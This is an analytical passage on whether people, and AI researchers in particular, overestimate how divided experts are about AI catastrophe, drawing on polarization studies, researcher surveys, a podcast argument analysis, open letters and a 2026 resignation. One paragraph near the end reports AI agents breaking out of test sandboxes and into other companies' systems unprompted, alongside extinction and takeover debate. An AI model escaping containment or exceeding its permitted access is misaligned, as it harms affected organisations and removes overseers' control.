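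Steiglechner and colleagues applied the model to German surveys about climate change from 2016/17, 2021 and 2023. Green party supporters became more alike between the first two surveys. In the model, a Green who has noticed this perceives more disagreement in the 2021 answers than one who still judges by the party's earlier range of views. Across the whole population, such updating increased perceived disagreement in 2021 but reduced it substantially in 2023, so in the model, changes within people's circles can make a society look either more or less divided. The idea still needs a direct test, because Steiglechner and colleagues calculated these perceptions rather than asking Germans how divided the country seemed to them.

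Van Boven, Judd and Sherman (2012), in *Political Polarization Projection*, argue that people who have thought hard about an issue and feel strongly about it assume that others have done the same, and so expect extreme views on both sides. This differs from the more familiar tendency to assume that other people share one's opinion. During the 2008 presidential campaign, the researchers asked a representative sample of Americans how much they favoured or opposed Barack Obama and John McCain. Respondents then adjusted five bars on a screen to show how many Americans they thought held each position, from strong support to strong opposition. The researchers measured perceived polarization as the standard deviation of each respondent's distribution around the neutral midpoint, a value that could range from 0 to 2.

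Among the 848 people with complete answers, those with more extreme views drew more polarized distributions. The correlation was 0.26, and the link remained when Van Boven and colleagues controlled for how strongly people identified with a party. But the drawings' polarization scores varied little, with a mean of 1.47 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Five equal bars would score 1.41. The regression results imply that people with the strongest possible preference between the candidates scored about 0.08 higher than people with none.

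The same data suggest that these respondents didn't exaggerate on average. Their own attitudes to Obama had a standard deviation of about 1.67 around the midpoint, but the distributions they drew averaged 1.48. For McCain the figures were 1.60 and 1.46. Perhaps people are reluctant to make some bars very tall and others very short. This method gave a different result from questions about where each party stands.

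### How much of the effect comes from the question

Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024), in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, directly tested how the question affects people's answers. Most earlier studies asked people to represent each party with a single point on a scale. Dias and colleagues instead gave people 20 tokens, each standing for one Democrat or one Republican, and asked them to place every token on an 11-point scale. Their five studies included 9,405 American adults, and the political issues were abortion, border control and gun control.

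One of these studies randomly assigned people either to give a single answer for each party or to place tokens. The table shows the gap, in scale points, between the average Democrat and the average Republican.

| Issue | Actual gap | Guess from single answers | Guess from 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 3.6 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Border control | 3.0 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Abortion | 3.7 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

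Using tokens removed between a third and a half of the overestimate. This may be because extreme people come to mind first. Participants tended to place their most extreme tokens early and add moderates later, whereas someone who gives a single answer may stop at the first person they think of. The wording seems to matter much less. In their online appendix, Dias and colleagues report that asking about "most" members of the other party instead of the "average" one changed single answers by only about 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

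Dias and colleagues also gave the token task to a representative sample of 2,069 partisans, whose guesses about the average party member were nearly right. The only clear error was that Republicans thought their own party about a quarter of a point more extreme than it was. Dias and colleagues conclude that earlier findings of false polarization may be partly an artefact of measurement, and that single answers may reflect people's stereotypes of the parties rather than their full picture of them. That seems fair, but in the randomized comparison, people who placed tokens still overestimated the gap by 1.3 to 1.8 points. Some of that overestimate may come from differences between the samples, because the participants in that study were online workers and the actual gap came from the representative sample.

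The study with online workers also tested whether people exaggerate because they don't try, or because they enjoy making the other party look bad. Dias and colleagues told some participants that placing their tokens more accurately would improve their chance of winning $100. The offer made their guesses about the averages less extreme in some cases, by as much as 1.8 points. However, the software failed to record some of this group's answers during the first half of the study. When Dias and colleagues reanalysed only the 927 people who took part after the fault was fixed, the effect was weaker, and only one of twelve estimates showed a clear move towards moderation. They didn't offer money for accurate single answers, so the study doesn't show whether it would have reduced the larger exaggeration in those answers.

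In the representative sample, the bigger mistake was underestimating how much opinions vary within each party. Members of both parties underestimated the standard deviation by more than half, and were almost as wrong about their own party as about the other. Careless participants who put all 20 tokens in one place would appear to make the same mistake, but the offer of money didn't generally make people spread their tokens more widely. So a Democrat may know roughly where the average Republican stands on guns and still be surprised by the views of most Republicans she meets.

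Druckman, Klar and colleagues have similar doubts about broad labels. In *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, they argue that questions about "Democrats" or the "Republican Party" make people think of politically engaged ideologues, so they report more contempt than they feel for ordinary supporters. Lelkes said in a talk titled *American partisans misperceive the diversity, not the extremity, of other partisans' attitudes* that inattentive participants also inflate the effect.

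The size of the error may also depend on the subject. Victoria Parker, writing in *The Atlantic* about her own surveys, reported that partisans repeatedly misjudged their opponents' views, but only on a particular kind of issue, and were more accurate on many standard policy questions. This is hard to reconcile with the election surveys, in which exaggeration appeared on all ten issues, unless the single-answer format produced much of it.

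### Correcting the error

The most obvious remedy is to tell people what their opponents really think. Fernbach and Van Boven describe an experiment in which some participants guessed opposing partisans' positions on issues such as a job guarantee, while others saw the real positions. Those who saw the real positions then described their own views as less extreme. The comparison isn't perfect, because guessing might have made the first group feel more partisan. *Partisans Overestimate Their Side's Intolerance* reports that information about people's own party also helped, raising political tolerance among the participants who had been most wrong.

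Beyond Conflict turned its immigration survey into a short video in which people discover how badly they have misjudged each other. Novak and colleagues report that the video reduced dislike and dehumanization of the other party in an experiment with 2,270 people. In a second experiment, with a representative sample of 1,594 partisans, it also reduced support for undemocratic practices but not for political violence. In a later Stanford competition among 25 interventions, the video did reduce support for violence, and its effect on dislike of the other party lasted at least two weeks.

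Novak and colleagues call the reductions significant, but in a sample of thousands even a small effect can be statistically significant. In the studies by Dias and colleagues, when people differed by one standard deviation in how varied they thought the other party was, they differed by only 0.14 standard deviations in how warmly they felt towards it. Even if that link is entirely causal, correcting the belief would probably change feelings only a little. There is also little evidence on how long the effects last. Novak and colleagues, whose organisation helped make the video, say researchers still need to establish whether such effects last outside a study.

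Another approach is to teach people about the bias itself. Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist?* describes experiments by Rodríguez and Halperin in which Europeans read a short passage about naive realism. Afterwards, they reported more acceptance of Moroccan immigrants' cultural differences than the control groups did.

Accurate information doesn't reliably reduce polarization, though. *(Mis-)Perceptions, Information, and Political Polarization* (Marino, Iacono and Mollerstrom, 2023) reviewed 52 papers about misperceptions of society, many of them on inequality and immigration. When experimenters gave people correct information, polarization rose more often than it fell. Different groups react differently to the same facts. If a figure on inequality moves left-wing voters further left and doesn't move right-wing voters, the gap widens even though everyone is better informed. When Marino and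 colleagues asked 900 Americans to guess the result of a real experiment of this kind, 52% guessed that polarization had fallen and only 22% that it had risen.

This doesn't contradict the results for the video, because the experiments in the review mostly corrected beliefs about society rather than about opponents. Someone who learns that the other side is less extreme than she thought can perceive less disagreement about abortion without changing her own mind, which leaves the actual disagreement the same. In other cases, the truth makes people look further apart. Marino and colleagues found that misperceptions about relative income often lead people to think they are more alike than they are.

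### From voters to experts

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent false polarization. Westfall and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which partisans overestimated their differences over whether English departments should revise the traditional literary canon. That dispute is probably the closest of these cases to one among AI researchers, because it took place within a profession whose members write for one another.

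Reading an opponent's papers should help against oversimplification, because a paper gives the reasons and qualifications that a party label leaves out. But people don't read a random sample of their opponents. The researchers who write most about AI catastrophe may be further from the middle than those who rarely mention it, just as officeholders can be further from the middle than voters. A safety researcher could then describe Yann LeCun's position accurately and still be badly wrong about the typical conference author. Small communities may also worsen the problem in Steiglechner's model. If everyone in a research group puts the risk between 20% and 30%, a visitor who says 5% may seem further away than she would in a department where answers range from 1% to 60%.

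Researchers can ask American voters which party they support, and voters usually know, but AI experts have no such parties, and "sceptic" is often a label that other people apply. Researchers need a definition of the group to calculate its real average and check guesses against it. Robinson and colleagues solved this problem by telling students to predict the answers of participants who had placed themselves at or next to the ends of a seven-point political scale. A study of AI researchers could similarly ask for predictions about the third of participants who gave the lowest probabilities of catastrophe.

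The ratio from the election surveys is even less likely to apply to AI risk. Perceived disagreement can be twice the actual disagreement only if the scale has room for it, and Roman Yampolskiy and LeCun are already at opposite ends. False polarization is more plausible between typical members of two groups, although its size would depend on whether researchers measured it in percentage points or log-odds.

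The token task would suit this question well. If concerned researchers placed 20 sceptics along a scale of probabilities, and sceptics did the same for concerned researchers, the results would show whether each side misjudges the other's average, the spread of its views, or both. With only 20 to place, participants might also think of people they know, which voters can't do for a party of millions.

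## What AI researchers believe about each other's views

There is little direct evidence on whether AI experts misjudge each other. A few surveys have asked researchers to guess their colleagues' opinions, but most of the guesses were about a whole field. People can guess a field's overall opinion correctly and still misjudge the camps inside it.

Suppose a field has two camps of equal size, whose average estimates of the risk are 5% and 25%. The field's average is 15%, and the gap between the camps is 20 points. Someone who guesses that the camps' averages are 1% and 29% gets the field's average right but overestimates the gap by 8 points. A second person, who guesses 15% and 35%, gets the gap right, although both guesses are 10 points too high. Only the first person shows false polarization, and a survey that asked people to guess only the field's average would not detect it.

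### Guesses about a whole field

The most detailed guesses about colleagues' views come from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) defined the field as everyone with at least two papers at its main venues in the previous three years. Of these 6,323 people, 327 (about 5%) completed the survey in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements, without a neutral option, and then guessed what share of the field would agree by choosing one of five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on).

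The table shows some results from the version that Michael and colleagues published in 2023. The average guess is calculated from the midpoint of each range, and the actual shares leave out people who didn't take a side.

| Statement (shortened) | Average guess | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should draw more on fields such as cognitive science | 53% | 82% |
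| NLP focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve AI's main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% |

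Participants made their largest error on a statement about scaling, guessing that 47% of their field agreed with it when 17% did. They therefore believed that a rather one-sided question split their field almost evenly. If 47% of a field agrees with a statement, two randomly chosen members will disagree about it 50% of the time, compared with 28% if 17% agrees. Michael and colleagues suggest that the popular discussion of ever-larger models didn't reflect what most of the field thought.

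On catastrophe, however, NLP researchers' average guess of how many colleagues took the possibility seriously was almost exactly right. Individual guesses were much less accurate, but those that were too high and too low cancelled out in the average. Across the whole survey, people who were "slightly confident" in their guesses missed by an average of 18.5 points, and those who were "completely confident" missed by 20.9. Some of this error was unavoidable, since even a person who picked the right range could be 10 points from the truth.

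Michael and colleagues warn that people who are unsure may guess near the middle. The published figures support this, since the average guess was closer to 50% than the real share was on 23 of the 32 statements. On the four statements that 86% to 89% of participants accepted, the guesses were 16 to 23 points too low. An error of that size in the other direction would account for more than half of the gap on scaling. Researchers may therefore exaggerate the controversy in their field less than the table suggests. The guess about catastrophe is harder to explain this way, because people with no idea would probably have averaged about 50%.

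The participants were also guessing the views of the whole field, but their guesses were compared with the answers of the 5% who responded. Americans made up 58% of participants but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 73% of participants were academics. On some questions, this could make a correct guess about the field look wrong. For example, 82% of academics thought that private firms had too much influence on NLP, compared with 58% of people in industry. But the mix of participants doesn't explain every gap between the guesses and the results. Even in industry, 68% wanted NLP to draw more on other fields, well above the average guess of 53%.

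The word "plausible" in the statement about catastrophe is a further problem, because a researcher who puts the chance at 1% and another who puts it at 40% could both agree with the statement. Participants may have known how many colleagues would agree but had little idea what probabilities those colleagues would give.

The survey provides some evidence about whether researchers actually fall into camps. People who thought language models could understand language were more likely to see recent progress as a step towards AGI and less likely to complain about the focus on scale. But Michael and colleagues couldn't cleanly divide participants into optimists and pessimists. The pattern of opinion that explained the most variance, roughly enthusiasm for scaling, accounted for only 11.7% of it. Hopes and fears also overlapped, since 32% of people who expected NLP to benefit the world in future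 found an AI catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who didn't expect it to. Participants never guessed how either group would answer, so the survey can't show whether the groups exaggerate their differences.

### Explaining other people's worries

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 671 participants rated how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". These answers are hard to check against the real differences, because "a moderate amount" could mean five years or fifty.

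Another question was how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and 16% said "not much" or "hardly at all". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts the first figure at 59% in the previous year's survey. The question doesn't specify whose concerns. Katja Grace and her colleagues, who ran the survey, suggest the answers may reflect a belief that the general public misunderstands AI.

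In the same survey, 58% of participants gave at least a 5% chance that such machines, if built, would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. If the 671 people were typical, at least one in eight must have given an estimate that high while blaming other people's concerns largely on misunderstanding. These views can be consistent, since a researcher may worry about systems that pursue the wrong goals and think that most other people worry because of films.

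Still, the pattern resembles the naive realism of the students in the Howard Beach study, who thought ideology had influenced other people's judgments more than their own. If AI researchers think this way about worried colleagues, they will probably expect those colleagues to hold cruder views than they actually do. The survey doesn't show whether researchers think this way, since the public may really misunderstand AI and researchers may not judge their colleagues as they judge the public.

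### Guesses about people who study the risk

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations. About 117 people received the survey and 44 answered. In the first of two questions, he asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical safety research. Before publishing the results, he invited readers to guess them in a post titled *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*.

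One reader expected a mean of 14% and a median of 6%, but the actual figures were 30% and 20%. The reader also guessed separately for each of two groups, which is rare in this literature.

| Average answer to the first question | Guess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI staff | 40% | 70% |
| Staff of other organisations | 7% | 18.7% |
| Gap in percentage points | 33 | 51 |
| Ratio | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.2 | 2.3 |

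Both groups were more worried than the reader thought. How well the reader guessed the gap between them depends on the scale, since the guess was too small in percentage points, too large as a ratio and nearly right in log-odds. This is only one person's guess, and the survey results are also uncertain because only five respondents said they worked at MIRI and 22 named another organisation.

Bensinger's own 2017 prediction was wrong in the opposite direction. He expected at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations to give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description (58%) did so. Bensinger notes that opinions may have changed in the meantime. But he worked at the most worried of these organisations, so he may also have overestimated how much other researchers agreed with him.

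The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found a similar error. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Participants also predicted each other's forecasts, and those most worried about AI overestimated others' forecasts of long-range risk.

This looks more like the reverse of false polarization, but it doesn't show whether concerned participants thought the gap between the two groups was smaller or larger than it is, because the "others" in the tournament included people on their own side. If they overestimated only the sceptics' worry, they would see too small a gap. But suppose the sceptics' average is 1% and the concerned group's is 20%, while a concerned participant guesses 3% and 40%. Both guesses are too high, and the perceived gap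 is 37 points when the real one is 19.

The tournament's organisers later brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says the quality of their discussions showed that the two groups largely understood each other's arguments by the end. That's encouraging, but someone can explain an opponent's argument well and still misjudge how many people accept it.

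People can also misjudge the views of their own community. In 2024, about 125 researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, rated how much they agreed with various statements and then how much they thought their community agreed. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives. They were much better at predicting which research directions were popular. The respondents had volunteered through online forums, so their views may have differed from those of the wider community they were asked about.

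These errors resemble those of American partisans who think their own side is more extreme than it is. They also fit a remark in *Community polls on alignment controversies II* that people have very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands. If the community's own members think it expects AGI sooner than it actually does, outsiders may well make the same mistake.

### What a direct test would need

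A direct test would start with a defined event, such as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Participants would estimate its probability and later answer a second version of the question, so that researchers could estimate how much of the spread in their answers is noise.

Participants would need definitions of "sceptical" and "concerned" before guessing, for instance the third of participants who give the lowest probabilities and the third who give the highest. A second comparison could group people by profession, such as safety researchers and other machine learning researchers. Participants should predict the answers of the people who take the survey, not of the whole field. Otherwise, a correct guess about the field could look wrong if the most worried people were also the most likely to respond.

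Each participant would then guess the whole distribution of answers in each camp. In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, Bensinger similarly asks readers to sketch the distribution they expect or the range of views within a group. Participants could divide 20 tokens among ranges of probability, as Dias and colleagues had people do for political opinions, if the ranges were narrow at the low end, such as 0.01% to 0.1% and 0.1% to 1%. Ten equal ranges would group a sceptic who answered one in a million with another who answered 9%.

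Accuracy should also pay. Michael and colleagues gave $10 to charity for each participant, however good the guesses were. A better scheme would reduce a bonus according to this penalty:

penalty = sum over all ranges of (guessed share − real share)²

Under this rule, people earn the most on average by reporting the shares they really expect. A concerned researcher who thinks that 30% of sceptics will answer below 0.1% would earn a smaller bonus, on average, by saying 60% to make them look reckless. The survey team could pay the bonuses as soon as the survey closed, whereas nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to reward it. Some randomly chosen participants should get no bonus, to show whether the money changes people's answers. The order of the questions should also be random, because thinking about the other camp may change what people say about their own beliefs.

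The guesses about MIRI led to a different conclusion on each of three scales, so the researchers would have to choose a scale in advance. They should also report the two camps' errors separately, because concerned researchers might overestimate the gap while sceptics underestimate it, and the average error could then be close to zero.

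## The public dispute in debates, interviews and open letters

Without direct tests, most people use interviews, podcasts, social media and open letters to judge how much experts disagree. The speakers are not a random sample, and the reasons some get heard affect how large the disagreement looks.

### Why a list of famous names isn't a sample

Writers often illustrate the dispute with a list of famous people's p(doom) figures. The blog post *On AI Doom* lists Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, at 25% and Elon Musk at 20%. But Amodei's figure is for a "really, really bad outcome" and Musk's is for human extinction, so Musk may well be more pessimistic. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning AI researcher, appears on many such lists at 10% to 20%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes that figure as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe, which is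 different from both Amodei's outcome and Musk's.

A list with one definition for everybody would still mislead, because journalists tend to quote surprising figures. Suppose 100 experts answer a well-defined question. Five say less than 0.1%, 90 say between 1% and 20%, and five say more than 80%. A broadcaster who wants a lively debate books one guest from each end every week, so viewers never hear from the 90 in the middle. The programme would look the same if the middle group shrank to 20, so viewers can't tell from it whether experts are polarized.

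### What podcast guests disagree about

Long interviews are more informative than lists of numbers because guests explain their reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Fridman interviews many of the best-known people in AI, often for two or three hours.

Language models did most of the analysis. They summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then split each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. They labelled every premise as a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They also added premises that an argument needed but the guest hadn't stated. About three quarters of the 1,943 conclusions needed at least one added premise. At each step, two models worked independently and a third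 made the final decision.

Koçak and colleagues then chose three topics: existential risk, jobs, and human relationships. Within each topic, they used the models to pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest and check whether one person could hold both. If not, the models searched for premises that contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a root if settling the others wouldn't resolve it.

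For example, Yann LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. The models found seven contradictions between their arguments, of which three were roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace (a forecast)
- whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones (a causal claim)
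- whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies when there is no second chance (which the models labelled a fact)

The other four depended on the forecast. One was about whether AI is more like a jet engine, which engineers made safer over decades, or a perpetual motion machine, which nobody can build. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable.

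The table shows the share of root contradictions of each kind. The figures in brackets show how common each kind of premise was in the arguments, and so how often it would cause a contradiction if guests disagreed about all kinds equally.

| Kind of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
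| Fact | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Value judgment | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

(The 33% is a share of all contradictions, not only roots.)

On existential risk, two thirds of the roots were causal claims or forecasts and 11% were value judgments. The moral share is probably smaller, because the models also counted standards of evidence as value judgments, such as venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Definitions account for 4%. So although people often use p(doom) to mean different things, few of their disagreements seem to be about words once they have a couple of hours to explain themselves.

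Relationships were the exception. Guests disagreed about whether an artificial companion can provide real human connection, which is partly a question of values and definitions. But the sample for that topic was small, so the excess of value judgments could be due to chance.

The study is weaker evidence about how polarized experts are. Koçak and colleagues picked existential risk partly because it was the most polarized topic in the podcast, so the fact that only 16 of the 209 conclusions about it were neutral doesn't show that almost every expert belongs to a camp. The labels also don't measure how far apart the guests' views are, so a guest who puts the risk at 2% and thinks engineers can handle it could count as an optimist alongside LeCun. And the labels apply to conclusions, not people. Koçak and colleagues had to discard 40 pairs because the same guest had supplied both the optimistic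 and the pessimistic conclusion.

There are other reasons for caution. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation, but they didn't check the later steps, in which the models labelled contradictions. The distinction between facts and other premises is also unclear. For example, LeCun claimed that people have no significant incentive to give AI systems a drive to dominate. The models labelled this a fact, though it sounds much like a prediction. The margins of error account for each conclusion appearing in many pairs, but not for guests who contributed several conclusions, so a few such guests could influence the results more than the statistics suggest.

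Koçak and colleagues also stress that they studied people's stated reasoning, which may differ from their private reasoning. A guest who cares mostly about liberty or progress may argue about engineering because that sounds more persuasive on a technology podcast. The main finding is still plausible, partly because a separate project reached a similar conclusion after concerned and sceptical forecasters spent months discussing AI risk.

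### What people are willing to sign together

Open letters can make people look more united than they are, because organisers want wording that many people can accept. In 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, as Veiga (2026) recalls in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. The statement gives no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

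In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Hinton signed it. Signing this statement doesn't require a high p(doom) either, since a person could support the ban out of worry about jobs or about who would control the technology.

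In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns of a real risk that, once AI automates AI research, progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of progress. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree that the tools should be developed.

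Some signatories added comments that give different reasons for supporting the same request. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that the world is in "a deadly race" and must slow down to survive. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at the company Inherent, writes that technology is neither good nor bad, nor neutral, and that society needs time to understand large changes. Christian Ryan of Anthropic wants American support for the sake of "the liberties of the free world".

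The letter shows that leaders of several companies are concerned about losing control of AI, but not what share of their staff agree. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen the letter.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on how to train AI models for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake.

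Several insiders publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

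Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo argues in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the two men agree only about the danger. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei wrote in an essay published the day before his CNN remark that pacing doesn't mean halting the training of models.

Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that timing explains much of the difference, because the American public had turned against data centres earlier in 2026. He also describes an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing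 it. This can happen whether or not the claim is true, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that more experts shared his view than had shared Leike's.

The replies from colleagues are better evidence, but they too come only from people who chose to speak. An Anthropic researcher who thought Coxon was badly wrong may not have wanted to say so in front of 100 million people.

Figures can also be attributed to the wrong person. Veiga reported for the Associated Press that Coxon put the chance of extinction within the next decade at 10%, which is probably a garbled version of Hubinger's figure. Coxon told the BBC that failing to slow AI down soon carries "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Listing Coxon's p(doom) as 10% may therefore understate his pessimism.

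### Do insiders soften their views in public?

In posts reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear privately. If he is right, the leaders of AI companies understate their concern in interviews.

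Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" in reply to the post that contained this claim. But the rest of his reply was about what staff believe, and he didn't accuse anyone of softening it. If Marks's remark about seniority is true, any softening would matter more, because senior people do most of the talking to journalists.

Later reports also suggest that private worry is common. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. The story relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). People who talk to reporters about safety are probably more worried than the average employee, though. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves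 for fear of damaging their reputations. Workers who won't raise concerns with colleagues are probably even less willing to raise them with journalists.

However, Coxon didn't name the people he had heard or say what probabilities they gave in private, so nobody can compare their private views with their public ones. Some of those leaders already sound alarmed in public. Amodei gave his 25% estimate publicly, and he warned days after Coxon's resignation that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. His private view is therefore unlikely to be far more frightening.

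Some sceptics suspect the opposite bias. Fortune (2026) reported their view that AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and Nolan put Anthropic's possible valuation at close to $2 trillion. Coxon denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt". He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but calling OpenAI irresponsible seems unlikely to promote it. Coxon's finances don't show what motivates the executives, who do have shares to sell and may want either to impress investors with AI's power or to avoid scaring them.

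People aren't always sincere in private either. In the 2024 survey of alignment researchers, most respondents thought their colleagues expected AGI sooner than those colleagues did. In a company where worry is normal, someone with doubts might keep quiet or sound more frightened than they are, in which case Coxon would have overestimated the fear around him.

Coxon is probably right that some senior people soften their views in public, because he worked at both companies and a current colleague endorsed his post. But there is no good evidence of how much. Researchers could find out by asking executives for anonymous estimates of a defined event and comparing them with what the executives say about it on the record.

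### How the sceptics replied

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied two days after the resignation. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon can testify to what many people at the two companies think, but doubts that they know much about how the world works beyond their technical field. He argues that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, somebody would have to explain how it would kill every human, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He also thinks that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

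Marcus writes that AI is already causing harm, expects superintelligence eventually, and calls the concentration of power in AI companies highly dangerous. He and Coxon both think that OpenAI and Anthropic are endangering the public. On television they would probably appear as opponents, because interviewers would ask them about extinction.

LeCun was blunter, saying he has "zero concerns" about human extinction and calling Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). That sounds more dismissive than his argument on Fridman's podcast that engineers could manage the risks by adding safeguards as systems improve. The two statements may express the same belief, but the headline quotes only the shorter one.

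Earlier in 2026, AI agents broke out of tests and into other companies' systems. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments that are supposed to contain the agents (Constantin 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Marks had cited the same incidents as a reason for concern, because nobody had asked the models to break out and researchers have no reliable way to align them. Both men accept that the break-ins happened, but they disagree about the cause, and therefore about whether better containment would solve the problem. This is the kind of disagreement that Koçak and colleagues found most often on existential risk.

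A senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop", according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Despite the article's headline, the split it describes is largely between AI researchers and that official.

### Who the record misrepresents

The public record probably makes the typical expert look more extreme than they are, mainly because typical experts rarely appear in it. A researcher who gives a 3% chance of catastrophe and works on something else has no reason to resign, and journalists have little reason to call them. Well-known sceptics do appear, but short quotations can make them sound more dismissive than their full arguments do.

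Public statements by senior staff at the leading AI companies probably have the opposite bias. Suppose an executive privately puts the risk at 20% but sounds in interviews as if they put it at 5%, and the typical academic believes it is 5%. Readers would see agreement despite a 15-point gap. The public record can therefore exaggerate how divided the whole field is while hiding a difference between the people building the most advanced systems and everyone else.

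That difference may have become easier to see since September 2026, when Hubinger and others began to speak more openly. Not every alarming statement since then is evidence of a change of mind, because some of these people may have been just as worried a year earlier and said less about it.

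## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a probability of catastrophe

Surveys reach some researchers who never appear on podcasts or sign open letters. The largest series that asks AI researchers for a probability of catastrophe is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People usually sum up its results with the median, a 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparable. The median doesn't show how much researchers disagree, because it would also be 5% if they all gave that answer.

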